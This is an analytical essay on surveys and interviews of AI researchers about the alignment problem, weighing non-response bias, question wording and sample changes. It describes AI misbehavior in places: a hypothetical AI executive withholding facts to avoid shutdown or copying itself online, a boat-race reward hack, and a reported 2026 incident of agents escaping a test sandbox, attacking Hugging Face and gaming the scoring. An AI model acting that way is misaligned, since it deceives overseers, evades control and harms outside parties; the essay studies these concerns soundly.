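A survey can show a shift when the field's opinion hasn't moved, if people who hold the opinion have become relatively more likely to answer. The size of that change can be calculated from the opinion's odds, which are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't. An opinion held by 70% has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. When people who hold an opinion are *k* times as likely to answer as people who don't, the odds among respondents are *k* times the odds in the field. So if the field's opinion never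 moved, *k* must have grown by the same factor as the odds among respondents.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 | Growth in *k* needed to produce the whole rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 70% | 2.4 times |
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | About two thirds | 86% | About 3 times |
| Work on it is at least as valuable as other work in AI | About one third | 70% | Between 4 and 5 times |

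The value rating changed most. The middle respondent rated the work as less valuable than other problems in AI in 2016 and equally valuable in 2023. Non-response bias could plausibly have grown over that time, because AI Impacts had become better known by 2023 and AI risk was in the news. If the bias grew by a factor of 1.5, the 21-point rise in support for safety research would shrink to about 12 points. It is very hard to believe that the bias grew by a factor of four when the invitation didn't mention risk. Non-response may have exaggerated these three rises, but they are too large for it to explain entirely.

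Small changes are harder to trust. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of respondents who gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance rose by four percentage points. An increase in *k* of less than 20% could account for that, and the response rate fell by a third over the same period.

Only 73% of participants in the 2022 wave finished the survey, a problem that Grace's reassurances about drop-outs don't cover. If the other 27% all left before the question about safety research, and none of them wanted more of it, the share wanting more would fall from 68% to about 50%, almost exactly the 2016 figure. The 2023 wave shows that this did not happen. In that wave 95% finished, 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, and the same worst case lowers that share only to about 66%.

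Drop-outs may also explain part of the fall, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, in the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. Only 559 of 738 participants answered that question in 2022, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If AI Impacts meant everybody to answer it in 2022, as it did in 2023, and only a quarter of the missing people would have given 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 42% and more than half of the fall would disappear. The whole fall would disappear only if fewer than one in fourteen of the missing people would have given 10% or more.

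### One side of the argument

The survey presents Russell's argument under his name, with no reply to it, and then asks "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts in front of them, because agreeing takes less effort than objecting or seems more polite. Survey researchers call this agreement bias. Answers to the importance question are easily affected by it, since three of the five options begin with "Yes", there is no "don't know", and many participants will have learned the subject from Russell's textbook.

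A modest amount of agreement bias could account for the 54% majority. The true figure would be 50% if one in nine of the people who really thought the problem "moderately important" had ticked "very important" instead. But agreement bias could hardly account for the 86% majority who called it at least moderately important, because more than a third of all respondents would have had to choose such a rating without meaning it.

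People can also agree that the argument points at an important problem for different reasons. One researcher may agree because she knows from her own work that software exploits badly written goals, even though she doubts that machines will ever try to protect themselves. Her answer looks the same as that of a colleague who accepts every step of the argument.

The value question is much less exposed to politeness, because it asks for a comparison and has a neutral middle answer. A polite respondent can easily agree that a problem is important, but she has no similar reason to rank it above her own. In 2023, 31% of answers were above the middle and 30% were below it. Part of the gap between the high importance rating and the middling value rating may therefore come from the form of the questions.

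AI Impacts has tested whether wording affects the answers to other questions. Different wordings changed the answers about dates and extinction, but not those about safety research. Grace and colleagues report no such test for the Russell questions in any wave.

AI Impacts could easily test whether Russell's text sways answers, because its software already assigns questions at random. Half of the participants could read the text alone, and the other half could also read a short reply, such as Ng's argument that productive work isn't yet possible. With about 660 people in each half, a difference of more than five or six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The organization did try out questions on volunteers who explained their thinking aloud. That helps to find misunderstandings, but a volunteer who understands the question can still agree out of politeness.

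AI Impacts has kept the wording of the questions the same, which makes the trend easier to trust. A constant bias towards "yes" raises the ratings in every wave, so it can't by itself produce a rise. However, AI Impacts lists changes to the order and flow of the questions among the differences between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and earlier questions can affect how people read later ones. This is another reason not to rely on small differences between those two years. Those order changes can't explain why the ratings rose between 2016 and 2022.

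### Critics of the survey's purpose

Dietterich also objected that some questions tell participants to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

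Both criticisms apply mainly to the questions about long-run outcomes and extinction. Russell's text does describe a mechanism, and participants who think such machines will never exist can tick "not a real problem", as 5% did. Dietterich also told Scientific American that most participants probably don't perform a careful risk analysis. That is a strong reason not to treat a 5% chance of extinction as a measurement of the risk, but a weaker objection to the three ratings, because researchers' untested impressions of what is worth working on still influence what they work on.

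Other critics pointed to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American links AI Impacts' funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and counts AI among the threats to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, said some people in AI are uncomfortable with this focus on existential threats because they think it crowds out other issues.

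Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than outsiders thought. Later, defending the methods, she added that funding for such work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anybody, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put it back. The funders' interests probably help explain why the survey includes Russell's argument and not, say, one about algorithmic discrimination, but they can't easily explain why answers to the same question changed.

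### Newcomers and new venues

The field grew quickly during these years, so each wave reached many people who could not have received an earlier one. Suppose that in the first wave 5% of respondents call alignment one of the most important problems in the field. By the next wave, half of the respondents are newcomers, of whom 35% choose that answer, while the longer-serving half still choose it at the old rate. The new figure is

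0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%

In this example, the share has quadrupled without anyone changing their mind. The field's opinion really has shifted, but through recruitment, so it would be wrong to credit the change to better arguments.

The assumption that half of the sample is new is realistic. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had typically worked in their area for five years, so about half of the 2023 respondents had entered it since 2018. It is less clear that newcomers' opinions differ as much as the example requires. Among all respondents in 2023, 58% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their field and 48% of those with 20 or more. If about half of the sample had less than five years, the share among them was about 61%, which is seven points above their longer-serving colleagues, while the example requires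 a gap of 30. However, these figures are about catastrophe, and newcomers may differ more on alignment.

Someone could also use the published answers to compare the 2016 respondents with people in the 2023 sample who had been in the field for at least seven years. A rise between those groups would be hard to attribute to newcomers, although the groups would still contain different people.

In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues checked whether this mattered by comparing authors from NeurIPS and ICML, who made up 58% of the 2023 participants, with authors who had published only at the four added venues. The two groups' expected dates for human-level AI differed by about a quarter of a year, and their dates for most tasks differed by less than half a year. The new venues therefore explain little, if any, of the 13-year shift in the human-level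 AI forecast since 2022.

The claim that authors from the original and added venues have similar opinions goes beyond the evidence, which compares only dates. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups' Russell ratings. Differences there could affect the share choosing the top importance answer, which fell from about 21% in 2022 (a second-hand figure) to 13% in 2023. If authors from the original venues had stayed at 21%, the added venues could explain the whole fall only if about 2% of their authors chose that answer. That is very low, so the change of venues probably explains at most part of the fall, if the fall happened at all.

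Mitchell thought that even six venues were too few because they leave out conferences that deal explicitly with ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. Authors at those conferences might well rate present harms above Russell's problem, so including them would probably lower the value rating a little. Mitchell also guessed that junior people would be more likely to respond because they have less email to answer. The lower response rate among highly cited authors supports this guess. The difference seems to have had little effect on the answers about catastrophe, since 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more, almost the same share as in the whole sample.

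The most serious gap in the sample is at the companies that build the most capable models. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers from these companies are probably under-represented, because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. Industry researchers who are invited are also less likely to respond. In 2023 the median respondents from industry and academia both put the probability of extinction at 5%, but the industry group includes only people whose employers let them publish. If company researchers have been disappearing from the venues since 2016, the gap also affects the trend, because each wave samples a slightly more academic group than the one before. AI Impacts can't measure this effect, because researchers who publish nothing never get onto its list.

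## Surveys that put the question differently

ESPAI participants read an argument that the alignment problem is serious, then rate that problem alone. Other surveys have listed alignment alongside other concerns, asked researchers to choose one main danger, or let them write down what worried them most. Depending on the format, the share of researchers concerned about alignment appears to range from a small minority to a majority.

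A researcher might rate the seriousness of AI misuse 9 out of 10, job losses 8 and the alignment problem 7. If she were asked only about alignment, she would call it very important. If she were asked to rank all three, she would put alignment last, and if she could name only her biggest worry, she would say misuse. If all researchers shared her views, one survey would find that everyone considers alignment very important and another that no one mentions it, and both findings would be accurate.

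### Beside twelve other issues

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019. All had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the conferences that supplied the first ESPAI sample. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

The team listed 13 "governance challenges", including data privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and value alignment. Each respondent saw five at random and rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" each one over the next ten years. They answered on a slider from 0 (not at all important) through 1 (not too important) and 2 (somewhat important) to 3 (very important), which allowed decimals.

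Value alignment averaged about 2.4 on a scale where 2 meant "somewhat important" and 3 meant "very important". Nearly every issue averaged around 2.5, so this score doesn't show that respondents considered alignment especially important. The top five issues were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Only competition between the US and China, at 1.8, fell far below the rest.

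Value alignment's position in the list is uncertain, because each issue had only about 200 ratings (524 × 5/13). If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.1, as large as the gap between value alignment and the typical issue. Respondents could also give full marks to all five issues they saw, which a strict ranking would have prevented, so the scores bunched near the top.

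Zhang and colleagues defined value alignment as AI systems that are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". This is broader than Russell's problem, and it overlaps with two issues that scored higher, self-driving cars and critical failures. The question was also about management by companies and governments. The team suspected that US-China competition scored low because researchers may consider the risk real but doubt that careful management would reduce it. A researcher who regards alignment as a technical problem for researchers to solve could have rated it lower for the same reason.

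American adults who answered similar questions in 2018 rated value alignment significantly higher than the researchers did, but the researchers rated critical failures slightly higher than the public did.

The same survey found that 68% of respondents in 2019 wanted AI safety, in a broad sense, to have more priority than it had. In the ESPAI, which has no 2019 figure, that share rose from 49% in 2016 to just under 70% in 2022, so most of the rise had probably happened by 2019. That was three years before ChatGPT, so public excitement over chatbots doesn't explain it. The 2019 sample came from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey and included some of the same respondents.

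### What researchers name for themselves

A team at University College London let researchers choose the topic by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers. The team had published its first results as *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In June and July 2024 it emailed 99,516 researchers, drawn from the author lists of 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI sections of the preprint site arXiv, and offered no payment. The final sample was 4,260 people working in 92 countries, of whom 3,718 wrote a response to the open question.

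In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by hand, after software failed to produce useful groups. The team ended up with 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three, so the shares total about 137%.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
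| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Alignment and control tied for ninth place with privacy, regulation and the poor performance of AI systems, and existential risk came sixteenth. O'Donovan and colleagues present the second result as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It does show that extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers. But it doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss the risk, just as the 10.6% figure for malicious use doesn't show that the remaining researchers are unconcerned about misuse.

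The ranking also depends on how the coders divided up the answers. They put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety", and gave the loss of human agency its own category. Adding those two categories and one for "advanced AI" to alignment and existential risk still gives at most 12%, compared with nearly 25% for four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use).

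The best evidence that the format matters comes from the same respondents, who also ticked harms on a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation, about nine times the share who named it as their main worry. At the same ratio, the 4.0% who named alignment would correspond to about 35% ticking it. This is only a rough illustration, since the ratio differs from topic to topic, but it makes the gap between this survey and the ESPAI look much less puzzling.

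The concerns researchers named also varied with their expectations about AI. About half of the sample thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

### The dispute over the two large surveys

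O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the questionnaire, but they analyzed answers from only 4.3% of those they invited. AI Impacts uses the lower figure when it contrasts the survey with the 2023 ESPAI, which 15% took. It also objects that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, chose the population in a way outsiders couldn't check, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

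The 2026 paper answers some of these objections. It specifies the four sections and the dates that defined the population. It explains the exclusions by saying that the team kept only completed questionnaires from people who had agreed to a consent form, which would mean that one in five people who finished had not agreed. The objection about non-response still stands. The team sent two reminders but didn't compare respondents with the people who ignored the reminders, and the paper concedes that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be typical.

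Response bias can't easily explain alignment's low ranking, though. If researchers who name alignment had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, its true share would be just under 8%, still below malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the ESPAI for asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They think this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. The last point also applies to the Russell questions, where a participant can't say that the concentration of power matters more than alignment. Open questions allow such answers, but they record what comes to mind first, so they may miss a considered opinion about alignment that a researcher would give only if asked.

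### One main danger from a short list

The newest survey asked AI researchers to choose the main danger of the next ten years. The cybersecurity news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, an article in the French business technology magazine Alliancy. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons, was chosen by 37.9%. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, meaning economic upheaval, weakened institutions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Fewer chose misalignment than either of these.

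In a sample of 103, those shares are 39 and 29 people. Of the other 35, at most 28 chose misalignment, or 27% of the sample. With 28 votes, misalignment would trail malicious use by 11, which is within sampling error. The order is believable mainly because larger surveys found the same one.

Alliancy gives no response rate and doesn't describe how Cybernews found its respondents. Because Cybernews covers computer security, it may well have attracted researchers who think about attackers. But the respondents don't seem especially alarmed or complacent. A little over 40% put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

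Nearly 40% of these researchers favored slowing the most powerful models and 15.7% favored a temporary halt, whereas 34% of ESPAI participants preferred slower progress in December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also reports a majority for slowing or stopping, apparently from the same survey. Support for slowing down may have grown in two years, but a small sample of unknown origin is weak evidence of that. Even if it has, misalignment was not the main reason these researchers gave for worrying.

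### Statements to agree or disagree with

Surveys can also ask researchers whether they agree with a claim. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did this in May and June 2022 with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It targeted people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. It reached 327 of these 6,323 people, about 5%, through a mailing list, a conference, Twitter, chat groups and personal emails to senior authors. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association.

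A narrow majority agreed that understanding the possible development of AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be "a significant priority for NLP researchers". With 327 respondents, the margin of error is about five points, so it is safer to call the field evenly divided. There was no neutral option, and the instructions told respondents to choose a side even if they leaned only slightly, so some of that majority agreed only weakly. A substantial minority also thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

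Outside the ESPAI, the first statement is about as close as any survey of ordinary researchers comes to a value rating, because it concerns what people in one field should spend time on. But it covers benefits as well as risks, and respondents could agree without choosing a topic to drop. Michael and colleagues' reason for asking also bears on alignment, since an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it.

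A statement can be worded so that almost everyone agrees with it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Few people would argue for an unacceptable balance, so the result is weak evidence of what the respondents would work on.

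Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked the same people to respond to contrasting statements. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program in Cambridge that also supported his study.

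Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". If everybody rated both statements, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too distant to worry about. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't need AGI. Or they may have thought that the profession should be concerned but that the matter wasn't urgent for themselves, much as ESPAI participants call the alignment problem important without rating it more valuable to work on.

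### How well researchers know the argument

Field also tested whether skeptics simply don't know the subject. Participants rated how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from general machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
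| Instrumental convergence (Russell's second premise, about self-preservation and resources) | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a way of representing how many variables depend on one another) | 41% |

Nearly two thirds of these experts didn't recognize the name of a central step in Russell's argument. Field's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Not knowing a term is also different from rejecting the idea, and 51% of the sample agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many machine-learning researchers didn't know standard terms from their own field either.

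Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. For familiarity with the alignment problem itself, the correlation was weaker, at −0.10. It is also unclear whether familiarity reduces skepticism, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

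His experiment was a better test. Participants answered the opinion questions before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. One came from Russell's reply on Edge, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but no passage produced a statistically significant change in opinions.

Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The result is still mildly reassuring for the ESPAI because it suggests that reading Russell's argument doesn't immediately persuade many skeptics. It can't rule out that participants politely agree with a text when the next question is about that text.

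### Panels of risk specialists

Some surveys with "AI experts" in the title recruit people who already work on risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons, and may revise their ratings in the next round. The panel rated the severity of 24 risks over five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses).

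"Dangerous capabilities" and competition between developers shared the highest average, 3.49. Weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information completed the top five. The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. That category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so its score is not a score for misalignment alone. AI systems that pursue unintended goals, which Saeri and colleagues mention as a separate emerging risk, did not make the top five.

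The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the panel as experts from industry, academia, government and the community. Many are also co-authors of the paper. The panel is well placed to compare risks, but it doesn't represent ordinary AI researchers, most of whom never chose to work on risk. The panelists also gave their final ratings after exchanging reasons, whereas conference authors answer alone in a quarter of an hour.

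O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, selected participants even more narrowly, mainly inviting people who had written key papers in AI safety and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the 515 people contacted (about 10%) rated areas of technical research from a list of 105. They judged each area's importance (whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress). The team multiplied the two average scores, each out of 5, to get what it calls promise.

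The top area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25, the product of its average ratings for importance (5.00, from three people) and tractability (4.25, from four). Respondents rated only areas they knew, so the ranking largely reflects small groups of specialists assessing their own work. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is unsurprising, because someone who thought safety research unproductive would probably not have written a key paper in it.

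The study is more useful for separating importance from tractability. The specialists rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with an extra $10 million. Some were in security engineering, while others were close to the core of alignment research, such as working out the mechanisms inside a model or getting it to reveal what it knows. Conference authors who call alignment important and hard, but not more valuable to work on, may be making a similar estimate with less information.

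### What holds across formats

Alignment's apparent support shrinks as the format makes it compete harder for attention.

| Format | Respondents | Result for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Rated alone, after Russell's argument | ESPAI, 2023 | 54% "very important" or higher |
| Rated in a list of scenarios | ESPAI, 2024 | 46% substantial or extreme concern |
| Chosen as the main danger | Cybernews, 2026 | At most 27% |
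| Named without prompting | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4% |

Different populations answered these questions, so the format can't explain the whole decline. But the University College London responses show how large the format's effect can be within a single sample.

Some findings don't depend on the format. Researchers put harm that people do with AI ahead of misalignment, whether they rate scenarios, choose one danger or write their own answer. The 2019 ratings similarly favored familiar problems such as bias and surveillance, though by small margins. Few researchers dismiss the concerns outright. Only 1.4% of those who answered the open question had no worry at all, and 17% of Field's respondents considered safety work a waste of time. About 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority in surveys from 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Two teams ran these surveys, but both recruited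 from leading machine-learning conferences.

None of the other teams asked ordinary researchers whether alignment work is more or less valuable than other work in AI, so the value rating comes from the ESPAI alone.

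## Interviews on why researchers take up alignment or leave it alone

In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent called the alignment problem very important but rated work on it only as valuable as other work in AI. Respondents tick a box for each rating and don't explain their choice. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each to learn the reasons for such views.

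### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates found 92 of the researchers by emailing a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. The email asked for opinions on the benefits and risks of AI and did not mention safety. As Gates recalls, usually fewer than 5% of people replied, and those who did probably were friendlier than average, had more time, or wanted the payment. Most of the 97 researchers were academics, and 38 were doctoral students.

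In a Stanford talk that June, Gates (2022) explained the order of the questions. Gates first asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, then what the world would look like in 50 years or more, which most researchers had never considered. Next, Gates asked when AI would be general enough to do the job of a chief executive.

Gates then used that imaginary chief executive to introduce the alignment problem. Its owners tell it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to express these wishes mathematically. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the claim that very intelligent machines won't pursue exactly the goals their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

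The last core question was about Russell's second premise, that an AI has an incentive to avoid being switched off. In the scenario, the AI executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, and they want a one-page memo, so it leaves out the facts that might make them refuse. If there was time, Gates also asked whether the researcher would work on alignment.

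Gates often argued back. When researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous machine, Gates replied that it might copy itself onto the internet first. This helped bring out people's reasons, but it also means the answers come from people who had just heard a worried expert make the case for concern. Thirty researchers said at some point that general AI would never happen, and nine of them also gave a date for it. In the four of these conversations that Gates's team checked, the researcher gave the date after saying it would never happen.

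### How many accepted the arguments

An assistant tagged most of the transcripts with some help from Gates, and nobody checked all the tags. If a researcher called an argument valid at any point, Gates and the analyst Maheen Shermohammed counted that person as accepting it, whatever else they said.

| Argument | People who gave an opinion | Called it valid at some point | Called it valid and never invalid |
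|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 (58%) | At most 37 (39%) |
| Incentive to avoid shutdown | 91 | 55 (60%) | At most 40 (44%) |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. On the alignment problem, 55 of the 95 people said "valid" at some point and 58 said "invalid", so at least 18 said both. Some of them may have changed their minds. Others may have accepted only half of the argument, since one can believe that systems will miss their designers' exact intentions and still doubt that this is dangerous. So the interviews can't show whether a majority agreed, even among the few who accepted the invitation.

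Reinforcement learning researchers train systems with explicit rewards and often see them exploit a badly chosen one. Of the 19 interviewed, 70% accepted the alignment argument, compared with 43% of the 19 in computer vision. The groups are too small to rule out chance, and Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, distrusts most comparisons between subfields. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments.

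### Who wanted to work on the problem

Gates got responses from 55 people about whether they would work on alignment, and 51 were clear enough to classify. Of those, three people already did such work, 13 were interested with reservations, and 35 said no.

Among people who gave a clear answer about working on alignment, those who accepted the argument were almost no more likely to be interested than those who didn't. Of the 37 who accepted it, 12 (32%) were interested or already working on alignment, compared with 4 of the 13 (31%) who didn't. But Gates often skipped the question with people who rejected the arguments, so as not to frustrate them. If everyone without a clear answer would have said no, the shares become 22% and 10%. In that case, accepting the argument might double a researcher's chance of being interested, but nearly four out of five of those who accepted it would still not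 be.

Gates thinks that believing general AI will happen is close to a prerequisite for worrying about it, and found more interest in alignment work among people who expected general AI soon. All three people already doing alignment work expected general AI within 50 years. None of the 21 people who consistently ruled it out showed interest in alignment work, but this is thin evidence because only about five of them answered the question.

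Gates had assumed that the question measured sympathy for the arguments but came to doubt it. Researchers seemed to be answering whether they were free to take on an alignment project related to their existing research. Some thought "alignment" meant ethics, and others said they already worked on safety, meaning problems with present systems. Some ESPAI participants may misread the value question in similar ways, although the survey shows them Russell's text.

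### The follow-up

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to take new actions in their work.

Twelve researchers reported a new action, which is a lot for one conversation, but this doesn't show that any of them changed research topic. The question allowed only yes or no, and Gates doesn't know what most of the actions were. The 12 included none of the 11 respondents who had expressed interest in alignment work during the interview. If interested researchers were as likely to act as everyone else, this would happen by chance about one time in six, so it doesn't prove that interest fails to predict action, but it gives no reason to treat interest as a plan.

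The study also had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't talked to Gates, and participants may overstate an interview's effect when the interviewer asks about it. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely than the rest to report a lasting effect on their beliefs (21 of 47, against 21 of 35) but more likely to report a new action (9 against 3).

### "It's too early"

Among the 73 researchers who thought general AI would eventually arrive, 40% mentioned a date 50 to 200 years away and 18% a later one. Some said that nobody can predict how such systems will fail until they are closer to being built. Gates has some sympathy for this view, because someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s, before deep learning, could hardly have made progress. Gates also thinks it probably makes sense to wait if general AI is 300 years away.

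The reply is therefore mostly about timing. Gates thought general AI might be 10, 20 or 40 years away, which would not leave much time. Alignment advocates add that designers need a solution before they build a system with an incentive to resist being switched off, because they may not get a second try.

Field later used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts and based his survey statements on them. Academics averaged 3.18 on a five-point scale, slightly on the "agree" side of neutral, for the statement that general AI is too far away to worry about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86.

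Twenty-one of Gates's interviewees had consistently said that general AI would never come. This objection had weakened by August and September 2025, when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves. Many still doubted that progress would become explosively fast, because computing power is limited or because it is difficult to tell good research ideas from bad ones.

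Part of the difference comes from who took part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, 11 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and 10 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The study's 80% therefore can't be compared directly with Gates's figures. The direction of the change is believable because timelines in the ESPAI forecasts, from a much broader sample, also shortened over the same years. But Field and colleagues focused on the path to automated research, its risks and its regulation, so their interviews don't show whether people who no longer thought it was too early also wanted to work on alignment.

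### Nothing definite to work on

Almost all of the 13 interested researchers told Gates they would first need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who weren't interested wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems.

Gates gave an example from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted an AI to win the race but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in a corner of the course, collecting the same bonus items over and over. The example illustrates a badly specified goal well, though it's easy to see why it wouldn't change a vision researcher's plans.

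Advocates largely accept the criticism. Gates concluded that philosophical arguments aren't enough and that researchers need concrete projects close to what they already do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports similar complaints from 17 interviews with safety experts, including that the field's arguments had been too theoretical.

More serious examples than the boat now exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarizes an outside investigation, which found that about 700 agents took part. Like the boat, they were mainly trying to game the scoring, in their case by finding out how the test was scored.

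A researcher who asked Gates for an example in a real system would have many to study today. These examples should make the work seem less vague and raise ratings of its value, but they may not make it seem more tractable, because an example of a failure doesn't necessarily show how to prevent it.

### Somebody else's job

Many of the 35 who said no felt that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. They had other interests and skills, or they didn't think they were close enough to the forefront of AI. Researchers also commonly assumed that companies, governments or society at large were already handling the problem or would deal with it in time.

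Gates replied that fewer people were working on the safety of advanced AI than on making AI more capable, and that the gap was growing. Gates also saw no economic incentive that would make companies align their systems with human values by default.

These answers are a better explanation of why researchers don't switch topics than of how they rate the value of alignment work. ESPAI respondents rate how valuable it is to work on the problem, not how valuable it would be for them to do so. A vision researcher who thinks other people are better placed to solve the alignment problem can still choose "more valuable" and keep working on vision. But if she thinks those people will solve it without more help, she has a reason to give a lower rating.

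Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, and Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews help explain why specialists chose this work but don't show how many of their colleagues would agree.

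### Careers and reputation

Some of the interested researchers Gates interviewed said they would need incentives to take up alignment. Academics who spoke to Field and colleagues in 2025 were blunter about the consequences of raising the idea of self-improving AI. A doctoral student said people who do so at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said academics see a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. A researcher at a leading company thought academics feared losing funding, whereas his own managers encouraged such discussions.

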